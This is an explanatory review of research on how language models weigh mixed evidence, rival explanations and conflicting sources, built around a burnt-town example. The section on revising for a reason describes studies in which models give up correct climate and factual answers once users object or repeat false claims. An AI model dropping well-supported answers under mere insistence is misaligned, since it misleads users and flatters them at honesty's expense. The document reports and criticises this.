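In twenty questions, any object will do, so a model can stay undecided without weighing the options. It can name different animals in two branches of the same game because it chooses one only when it has to write an answer. It might name an earthquake in one branch of a conversation and an attack in another for the same reason. Some newer interfaces keep a model's written reasoning between turns, so a list of rival explanations can carry over if the model writes one.

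### Evidence, belief and assertion

Moore's paradox concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the paradox to test 12 models. The models judged what a fictional speaker, Robin, might say in situations that varied her evidence and her beliefs separately. The study doesn't measure what the models themselves believe.

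The models rated four statements: that something is so, that it isn't, that Robin doesn't know, and the paradoxical sentence. In three of the four model families, the ratings mostly followed a rule that Robin should assert what she believes, even when her evidence points the other way.

In one situation, a thing looks different from each of two sides, and Robin has no view. The smallest Qwen model, with reasoning switched on, gave "I don't know" 0.82 of its total rating, compared with 0.89 when Robin had no evidence. The model therefore responded to conflicting evidence almost as it did to no evidence, but none of the four statements would have let Robin say that the evidence was mixed.

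In two other situations, a sign says that, for example, a gate is closed, but Robin's glance suggests it is open, and she believes it is. The model gave "it is not closed" 0.66 when Robin thought the evidence favoured a closed gate and 0.79 when she thought it favoured an open one. The balance of evidence had some effect, but Robin's belief mattered more.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the models which situations Robin might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had indicated that she would not say it, depending on the model family. In their written reasoning, they mostly recalled a rule about the paradox or reinterpreted the sentence, and never used Robin's evidence and belief to work out what she could assert. Written reasoning may not match the underlying computation, but the inconsistent ratings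 are also evidence that the models did not work this out. Similarly, a model could write that historians disagree about a town's destruction by repeating a sentence it has read, without comparing any of their arguments.

### Rival hypotheses during reasoning

Very small networks can track the probabilities of several possibilities at once. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes networks trained on the output of an artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who saw only the output would assign each state a probability. The researchers recovered those probabilities from the network's internal activations with a simple linear formula. Learning to predict the next token can therefore lead a network to keep updating such probabilities, at least when it has seen a great deal of data from one simple process. Interpreting historical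 evidence also requires coming up with the hypotheses before weighing them.

A medical case comes closer to contested evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model chose what to ask about a pregnant patient. Features for pre-eclampsia, the leading diagnosis, were active alongside features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. The model was likely to ask about signs of pre-eclampsia, such as disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The alternative diagnosis was evidently available to the model, but the experiment did not show that the model had weighed it against pre-eclampsia.

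Other studies test whether models represent more than one route to a solution. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used path-finding problems with two correct paths and a decoy. Before the model answered, its internal states carried more information about the correct path it did not take than about the decoy. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) studied models that reason in internal states instead of words, and found support spread over about three or four solution paths at once. However, two solution paths can both be correct, unlike competing explanations of a fire.

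Some of these results also have simpler explanations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that models said to search several paths in parallel had also trained on worked solutions, while the non-reasoning models they outperformed had not. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that researchers may be able to read an unused alternative from a model's internal states even if the model never computed where it leads. The states might only encode how the parts of the problem relate, or the decoding program might have learned to reconstruct the alternative on its own.

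Braun and colleagues can also follow their signals for conflict and other kinds of doubt from token to token as a model reasons, but they can't follow the rival explanations themselves.

### What would show a comparison?

To compare explanations, a model has to connect each one to the evidence. If researchers identified internal signals for the three possible explanations for the burnt town and for how relevant each find is, they could change one signal at a time and check whether the model's probabilities moved as Bayes' rule requires.

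| Change inside the model | Earthquake | Attack | Accidental fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Suppress the attack reading | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Treat the arrowheads as irrelevant | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Treat the fallen walls as irrelevant | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Suppressing the attack reading only moves its probability to the other two, which could happen even in a model that had never used the evidence. Discounting a find is more revealing. Without the arrowheads, an attack should become no more likely than an accident, and without the fallen walls, the earthquake should drop from first place to last. If a model passed both tests on an invented town, whose story it couldn't have read, that would be strong evidence that it compares the readings. Hanna and Mueller changed the readings, as did Anthropic's researchers, but neither group changed the link between the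 readings and the evidence.

The questions a model asks could also help test whether it is comparing explanations. The system in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and asks whichever question best distinguishes between them. In the medical case, the model asked about disturbed vision, which is a typical sign of pre-eclampsia but also helps distinguish it from a gallbladder disorder. The model may have asked for either reason. Researchers could replace the gallbladder disorder with a condition that disturbs vision just as often. A model that was comparing the two diagnoses should then ask about something else, while one that had only linked the leading diagnosis to its typical signs would ask the same question.

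## Can models weigh mixed evidence well?

A model could represent several readings and still misjudge how much each finding should count for or against them. Researchers can test this from outside by measuring the weight of evidence that a model gives each finding, expressed as the change in its log odds:

w = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The weight of a finding is usually measured in decibans, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so a factor of ten is 10 decibans. The table applies this to the burnt town.

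| | Weight (decibans) | Odds of attack to earthquake | Log odds (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finds | | 2:1 | +3.0 |
| Arrowheads | +4.8 | 6:1 | +7.8 |
| Fallen walls | −8.5 | 6:7 | −0.7 |

The fallen walls weigh almost twice as much as the arrowheads and point the other way.

### Weighing experimental results

In October 2026, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* introduced EDB-Bio, a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of similar drugs or cells, but never the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly. It then outputs the probability that that experiment supports the hypothesis.

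The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not do significantly better than that forecaster.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, each model gave the true one the higher probability about three times in four, so the models did extract something from the evidence. Their main fault was giving probabilities that were too low overall. Most experiments of this kind probably find no effect, so low estimates may suit real research better than a benchmark in which half the hypotheses are true. But when the researchers told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models ranked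 the hypotheses less accurately.

The models also overreacted to individual results. The researchers compared the weight a model gave to a result with the weight the outcomes justified. The ratio of justified to given weight should be 1, but it was below 1 for every model. It was lowest, at 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without written reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. If a model overreacted that much to the arrowheads, it would move the odds of attack against earthquake from 2:1 to about 9,000:1, instead of 6:1.

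On average, supporting results raised the models' probabilities, opposing results lowered them, and inconclusive results had little effect. However, the models disagreed with biologists about which results mattered most. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works by the same mechanism. Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries covering the whole genome than to specific measurements, although the summaries bear only indirectly on any one gene.

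When a model considers a supporting result and an opposing one together, their combined weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined weight differed from that sum by 7.54 decibans, enough to change the odds more than fivefold.

The researchers also asked models to choose which experiment to look at next. The best prompted model's choices removed an average of 0.062 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.023 for random choices. A procedure that used probabilities from a model trained on the benchmark to calculate which experiment would be most informative removed 0.155 bits. When the researchers asked a trained model to choose directly, without this calculation, it did no better than the other models.

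EDB-Bio tracks one hypothesis at a time, which can hide changes in the probability of rival hypotheses. In the burnt town example, the probability of an attack starts and ends at 0.40. From that number alone, the two finds would seem to have cancelled each other out, but they made an earthquake the most likely explanation.

### The same answer from different amounts of evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study this with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

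p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

Li and colleagues gave nine open models the same 64 tosses in two forms, a record that listed every outcome and a summary that stated the totals. They then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model:

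w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old share of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new share. The researchers asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next one. The wording should make no difference, and an ideal observer would get 64 for both questions. The table gives the results for four of the models.

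| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Suppose, for example, that half of the old tosses were heads, and then 12 of 16 new ones are. If the old evidence is worth 64 tosses, the estimated chance of heads should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. If it is worth 9, the estimate rises to 0.66, and if it is worth 151, only to 0.52. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest models were.

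Layout also mattered. When the new tosses appeared on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line, they barely affected three models' predictions of the next outcome.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of their evidence and judge its weight afresh each time from the text. Their best support is that when three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the totals and then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or as a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also did well, giving both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

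Any chatbot that replaces a long conversation with a summary could have this problem. The summary might preserve the conclusion that an attack is twice as likely as an earthquake, but when the user mentions the walls, the model could hold on to that conclusion too firmly or drop it too easily. Writing out totals solves the problem for coins, but historical evidence has no such totals.

### When sources disagree

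The coin tosses and experiments come from sources that the model has no reason to doubt. Web pages are less dependable, so a model that reads several has to judge which are reliable. In 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues studied this with ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages on each side. They found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

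The models in that study are now old, but researchers still use the dataset. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) used it in *Task Matters* to study documents that contradict what a model learned in training. They picked questions that a model answered consistently across different wordings. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, supported a plausible alternative, or supported an absurd one. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to ejected boulders, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one is an alien dance party.

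When asked to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the question came with a passage that agreed with that knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 71.8% with an absurd passage and to 33.7% with a plausible one that disagreed. When asked to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones, because its own knowledge interfered.

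Another of their tests, closer to contested evidence, gave models two contradictory passages and required them to recognise both answers as possible. The models did worse when the alternative answer was plausible, which is when a reader most needs to see both. Scores ranged from 41 to 61 out of 100 in those cases and from 46 to 67 when the alternative was absurd.

This comparison is uncertain because *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported the opposite for three small models, whose accuracy was at least 10% higher with plausible alternatives. The later version covers six models and uses a different score, which gives partial credit.

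Repetition also affected the models' answers. A second copy of a passage adds no evidence, because it matches the first whether or not the passage is true. Yet when Sun and colleagues repeated the plausible alternative, the share of errors in which a model gave only that alternative rose from 23.1% to 48.1%, although the total number of errors fell. On the web, where many sites copy the same claim, a model could treat one source as a consensus.

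The same interference can affect the AI judges that many studies use. Sun and colleagues gave a model a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and asked whether people can treat a toothache at home. The model's answer matched the passage, as the task required, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less often than they agreed with one another. An audit such as DeepTRACE, in which GPT-5 sorts statements into sides, could have a similar bias on questions where the judge favours one side.

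### Why a fixed rule for trusting sources fails

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows mathematically why neither always relying on the document nor always relying on the model's memory can be the best rule everywhere. In May 2024, a search engine's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce because it had followed a joke on a forum. A system that relied only on its memory would have avoided that mistake, but it would also miss every recent discovery.

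They give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Let π be the share of documents that give the right answer. If a rule ignores π, its average score is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. On a graph of score against π, this is a straight line.

For example, a rule that always trusts the document scores 2π − 1, where π is the share of documents that are right. If the model's memory is right 60% of the time, whatever the document contains, always trusting memory scores 0.2. Trusting the document scores 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.4 when 30% are, so it beats trusting memory only in the first case. The two rules score the same at π = 0.6, so a system that knows π can switch rules there and do at least as well as either rule at every value of π. The proof assumes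 that settings differ only in how often the documents are right.

It might seem that a system could do without π by measuring how strongly the two sources disagree. Pham Van and Tran use Bayes' rule to show why this fails. When the document and the model's memory disagree,

log odds that the document is right and memory wrong = log prior odds + weight of evidence

When a document contradicts a model's memory, at least one of them is wrong. The size of the disagreement is no evidence of which one, because each differs from the other by the same amount.

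AdaCAD is a method that makes a model favour a supplied document more strongly the more the document changes the model's word probabilities. Pham Van and Tran tested it on GRACE, a benchmark in which they kept each question fixed and altered the facts supplied with it. When those facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average push towards them was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. On 267 cases where the model's own answer was right and the supplied facts were wrong, the model answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time without it, mostly because it abstained more often without AdaCAD.

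Their own system has the model write notes from its own knowledge, estimates how reliable each note is, and then adjusts for a value of π that the user supplies. With one model, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But the system needs a model with some knowledge of the subject. On questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 when the model just read the document.

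Users also rarely know π, whereas the researchers supplied its true value when they compared different mixes of right and wrong facts. Two historians might reasonably disagree about how often a medieval chronicler is right, and so reach different conclusions from the same chronicle. If a model assumes one value of π without stating it, users can't see this reason for the disagreement.

### Explaining both findings

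Two sources that seem to contradict each other can both be right. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" can both be true if Cassie buys it for her colleagues. Similarly, an earthquake during a siege would explain both the arrowheads and the walls in the burnt town.

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 models to reconcile 195 pairs of statements. Another model judged an explanation successful if it didn't contradict the first statement and if, combined with that statement, it made the second very likely. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, succeeding 62.6% of the time, and no open model exceeded 55%. Most explanations were compatible with the first statement, and those that failed usually did so because they didn't make the second likely enough.

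Chan and colleagues found that each doubling of output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and the difficulty of the pair. All 13 models did better with reasoning switched on than off, so this doesn't show that reasoning does harm. Models may instead write more when they are stuck.

The scores are rough, because the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The test also didn't measure how probable the explanations were. An earthquake during a siege requires two disasters at once, so it should have a low prior even if it fits the finds well. A model that comes up with an explanation reconciling the evidence still has to weigh it against the others.

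### Revising for a reason or giving way

A user's objection, given without a reason, is weak evidence that a model's answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection is then three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so it lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1. The model should reduce its confidence to 75% and keep its answer.

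If a user repeats an objection without adding evidence, a model should hardly change its confidence in its answer, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. If the user provides a new document or points out a specific error in the reasoning, the model should revise its confidence as far as the new evidence warrants, but no further just because the user insists.

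UNESCO and University College London presented a large test of this, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The test covered up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

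InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news article, reports that the best models got 88% to 96% of basic facts right, but only 71% to 77% when judging whether particular evidence supported a scientific claim. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged correct answers from 15 models, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About 80% of the reversals came after the first objection.

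The IBTimes UK headline *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) probably doesn't mean that each model abandoned every correct answer. If accuracy started near 90%, a 35-point fall would leave about 55% of answers right. That is still a serious failure, because the questions concerned established science, where a user's disagreement alone should carry very little weight.

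The University of Arizona News article *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes how researchers at the university tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations. When a user kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation, so they were not weighing the evidence consistently.

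All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. Some of that could be reasonable, since a model that knows little about a subject should be less sure of its answer and easier to persuade. But it should still need some evidence to change its answer, and a repeated assertion provides almost none.

Four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. That figure means little without knowing how often the same models abandoned correct answers, because a model that reversed every challenged answer would also correct all its errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, was also rated the most persuadable of the seven, but mostly because its sarcastic replies were hard to interpret.

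A better test would give the same model good reasons in some conversations and only repeated assertions in others. In the burnt town example, the model should barely move from its estimate of 0.40 when a user keeps insisting on an attack, but should move to 0.67 when a user shows that the walls fell a century after the fire.

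## Does asking for several interpretations work?

Some chatbots compared interpretations of Finland's NATO membership without being asked. Users can't count on that, but they can ask for several interpretations. The request might be a few words about balance, a demand for a list with probabilities, or instructions for building a table. Users have to repeat it in every conversation unless a developer adds it to the model's standing instructions or trains the model to give several answers, as researchers have done for differential diagnosis.

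### Asking for balance

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model for balance makes its reports less one-sided. A model splits each report into separate claims and checks each claim against each document provided for the report. It labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The score is the share of claims that are conflicted, so lower is better.

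Checking the documents separately reveals faults that older measures miss. FActScore, a 2023 measure of factual accuracy, counts a claim as supported if any document supports it. In one example, a report contained six claims that each had some support, so FActScore would have given it a perfect score. But other documents contradicted four of the six claims, which gives a conflict score of 0.67.

A report can avoid conflicted claims by qualifying them, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. For example, "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a page about severe allergies. Both that page and pages that recommend vaccination support "Most people should get vaccinated, but some people with severe allergies should not."

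Liu and colleagues checked the labels using ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 examples they assembled from existing datasets. Of these examples, 1,280 contain a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported matched the datasets' own labels.

They then took 100 disputed topics from ConflictingQA and asked three models to write a three-paragraph report on each, using web pages from both sides. The plain prompt only asked for the report. The balanced prompt also told the model to be cautious, hedge and consider all perspectives. The detailed prompt gave rules, such as attributing information to its source and making definite claims only when the sources agree. The table shows the share of conflicted claims.

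| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

No prompt improved the score by more than 0.02, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's score worse. Liu and colleagues suspect the scoring is partly responsible. A model that follows the attribution rule may write "A reports X" and "B reports Y". The scoring method splits these into two claims and may count both as conflicted, although a reader would see both sides.

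Suppose a one-sided report makes ten claims and five are conflicted, so it scores 0.50. If the model adds the opposing claim in each of those five cases, ten of the 15 claims are conflicted and the score rises to 0.67. The more balanced report gets the worse score, so an unchanged score could hide a real improvement. This could account for the whole null result under the detailed rules. It probably explains less of the result for the balanced prompt, which didn't ask for attribution, although a model that acknowledges other viewpoints may also put them in separate sentences. The test therefore shows that models rarely combined the two sides into one qualified claim, but not whether the reports became more balanced.

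A second score, the average share of contradicting documents per claim, was 0.146 for GPT-5.4-Mini with the plain prompt. Since about half of its claims were conflicted, on average no more than about 28% of the documents that took a side on a conflicted claim contradicted it. Many of these claims therefore agreed with most of the documents, and some may have been well supported but disputed by one unreliable document. The method can't identify those claims because it treats all documents as equally reliable.

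### Showing the model its conflicts

Liu and colleagues also gave models the results of the conflict check and asked for a new answer. In one example, a model first answered without qualification that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supported this and five contradicted it. The new answer included the security advantages that most of the documents described and added the other document's point about a risk that depends on how the network is configured.

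The experiment used two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and supplied ten web pages for each question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with a plain prompt, 86.8% when told to watch for contradictions, and 89.0% after feedback about specific conflicts. Feedback raised the other three models' accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over the plain prompt.

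When the check had found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One of the right answers that became wrong in the study was about chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum is illegal but chewing it is not. Several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too, and the model switched to their answer.

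Feedback also gave the models a second attempt, which the instruction alone did not, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question. Every TruthfulQA question has a right answer, so the result shows that feedback helps a model choose between conflicting pages, which is a different skill from presenting both sides. Still, the revised IPv6 answer included a fact that the first answer had left out. A user could try the same approach by asking a chatbot to list the claims in its answer that any of its sources contradict, and then asking for a rewrite.

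### Asking which answers conflict

In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) made a more specific request and found a larger effect. They built 677 questions about climate and health from fact-checking datasets, averaging between five and six passages each. For 269 of the questions, at least two answers in the passages conflict. A good response gives every answer and makes clear which pairs can't both be true. For example, 0.45°C and 0.8°C conflict as estimates of the warming caused by greenhouse gases, but dogs, cats and ferrets can all be correct answers to which pets can test positive for the coronavirus.

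With a plain prompt, eight models conveyed between 38% and 68% of the conflicts. Telling the models to identify and indicate conflicts raised those figures by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 37.8% to 65.4%, and OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight, went from 67.8% to 84.4%. The improvement depended on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Conflicts conveyed, plain prompt | With the instruction |
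|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 54.5% | 71.3% |
| Open, and all the answers conflict | 53.1% | 72.9% |
| Open, and only some of the answers conflict | 46.0% | 53.3% |

The last row is probably closest to real disputes, in which experts agree on some points and disagree on others. It also shows the smallest gain, and the margins of error on its two figures overlap.

An annotator read 160 of the responses to the plain prompt and found errors in half of them. In 42% of these cases, the model gave only one of the answers. In 17%, it merged the answers into a vaguer one, for instance by averaging two numbers. Averaging 0.45°C and 0.8°C would hide the disagreement and give a figure that neither source reports. In 13%, the model invented information to make the answers agree.

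The instruction to look for conflicts slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without any, by up to 5.5 points out of 100. A user who asks for conflicts on every question may therefore get slightly worse answers to the settled ones.

Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two studies. An answer such as "One study reports 0.45°C, whereas another reports 0.8°C" would get full credit from Nachshoni and colleagues, but could count as two conflicted claims under ConflictScore. The models and tasks also differed, so the results don't contradict each other.

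### Asking for a list with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues designed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling to counter mode collapse. It asks the model to sample five responses from the full range of possibilities and give each a numeric probability. A variant asks for responses with a probability below 0.10, to bring out unusual ones.

The idea is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request, so a user can get more variety by requesting a set of responses that would typically be varied. A request for one joke about coffee produces the most familiar joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities produces a set that resembles the range the model learned in pre-training. In creative writing, asking for several responses with probabilities made them 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, and larger models tended to benefit more.

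Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain instruction to generate all the answers to simple questions. When models could give up to 100 answers, the effect of asking for probabilities ranged from a 5.7-point drop to a 6.3-point gain in the share of answers they covered, depending on the model and the prompt format.

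For contested evidence, a list of interpretations is more useful if its probabilities are sound. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts. The averages closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match). According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the paper's calibration checks for countries and programming languages also used frequency in text. For the burnt town, a probability that passed this check would reflect how often writers mention an attack rather than how well the finds support one.

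Stated probabilities have other problems. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites earlier work that found models often overstate their confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that if a model is told a coin has a 70% chance of heads, it will repeat the figure correctly, but its internal probabilities when it simulates a toss don't match that figure. A model that states 0.47 for an earthquake may therefore name the earthquake much more or less than 47% of the time when asked for a single cause.

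An alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this isn't dependable. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that these counts were better calibrated than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better overall for GPT-5.4-nano.

The order of the probabilities may be more reliable than their values. *IDEA* (2026) tested models on 7,680 pairs of cases in which one case had all the favourable factors of the other and at least one more. Models rated the stronger case at least as likely as the weaker one 87.6% of the time. But ties counted as correct, so a model that gave every case the same rating would have scored 100%. The test also compared one outcome across two cases, whereas a user asking about a burnt town needs to rank three explanations of the same finds.

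### Comparing readings in a table

A user can also ask the model to show how it reached its ranking. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from intelligence analysis, uses a table with rival explanations in columns and evidence in rows. The analyst works across each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation. In the table for the burnt town, "inconsistent" means the find would be surprising under that reading, not impossible.

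| Find | Attack | Accidental fire | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and charred beams | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Arrowheads in the layer | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Walls fallen one way | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Number of inconsistent finds | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ash is consistent with every reading, so it doesn't help us choose between them. If it has a probability of 0.9 under each one, Bayes' rule leaves the priors of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 unchanged. Ten more finds of this kind would also leave them unchanged, but a report that listed all of them as consistent with an attack would look well supported.

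The method favours the explanations with the least evidence against them. Here it ranks the accidental fire last and the attack and the earthquake as tied. The full calculation gives the attack a probability of 0.40 and the earthquake 0.47. The table doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the priors and the strength of each find. Asking for probabilities as well as the table would fill both gaps, if the probabilities were sound.

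Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built this kind of table into a tool for working with a collection of documents. A model finds the relevant evidence and marks whether each piece supports or opposes each rival claim. The evidence that best distinguishes the claims appears first. The user can correct a mark, or set a piece of evidence aside and see how support for each claim changes.

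One demonstration used five reports to ask whether the United States could end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Much of the evidence, such as the country's reliance on China and its limited refining capacity, was compatible with both "yes" and "no". The comparison showed that the reports didn't settle the question, and that the answer depended on how fast the country and its allies could expand processing and magnet production. An ordinary summary might have listed the problems and possible remedies without showing this.

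Another demonstration shows why counting evidence can mislead. Sixteen pieces of evidence supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and four opposed it. But 12 of the 16 came from studies in mice. In the trial on patients, 27.7% of those given the drug with an existing therapy responded, compared with 36.0% of those given the existing therapy alone.

Vink and colleagues chose these examples themselves. They also showed the tool to four experts in guided sessions, but didn't compare it with an ordinary chatbot, so nobody yet knows whether it improves people's judgement. The experts thought a source's weight is a separate question from which side it supports. A lawyer, for instance, would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than lower-court rulings.

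### Do structured techniques help models?

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques like this help models come up with good explanations. They created 988 cases by removing the conclusions from finished documents, such as research papers and accident reports. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses for each case. Another model then compared pairs of responses, judging how well they used the evidence and, where several hypotheses were possible, how broad a range they covered. Its overall ranking of the models was close to that of human experts.

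Zhong and colleagues had each model answer the cases directly, and again with access to 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58, on a scale where direct answers averaged between 1,308 and 1,645. They conclude that the effect depends on the model.

The ratings for individual fields suggest that the result also depends on the task. The models had to give a single main hypothesis in three fields but could give as many as they liked in the other three.

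| Fields | Hypotheses requested | Average change in rating | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | One | −25 | 3 of 15 |
| Finance, computer failures, accident investigation | Any number | +25 | 11 of 15 |

Techniques for comparing explanations may help mainly when the answer can include more than one. But the fields differ in other ways too, and Kimi K2.5 accounts for much of the average gain in the second group, which is about 16 points without it. Because the models chose which techniques to use, the results don't show how well Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works by itself.

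Some models found several plausible explanations while working through the techniques and then left most of them out of the final answer. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. A user who asks for a table of explanations should also ask the model to include in its conclusion every explanation it hasn't ruled out.

### Having models debate

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Most research on debate measures accuracy on questions with known answers, and finds that the discussion itself adds little. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% when it answered alone and 76.9% when several copies took a majority vote without discussion. Voting accounted for most of the gains that people had credited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also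 found that debate beat voting only slightly on average. On a set of hard exam questions in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 66.7% when each copy checked its own work alone.

Voting is a poor method for contested evidence because it keeps only the most popular reading. Debate between copies of a model could in principle do better by bringing out the arguments for each side, but it tends to make the copies agree. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing each other's.

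On questions with known answers, debate among three copies of a model was about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote for two of the three models tested, with a smaller and uncertain gain for the third. But debate also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with the control. In longer debates, the three copies came to count as roughly one independent opinion, so a user who saw them all agree would overestimate the support for their answer.

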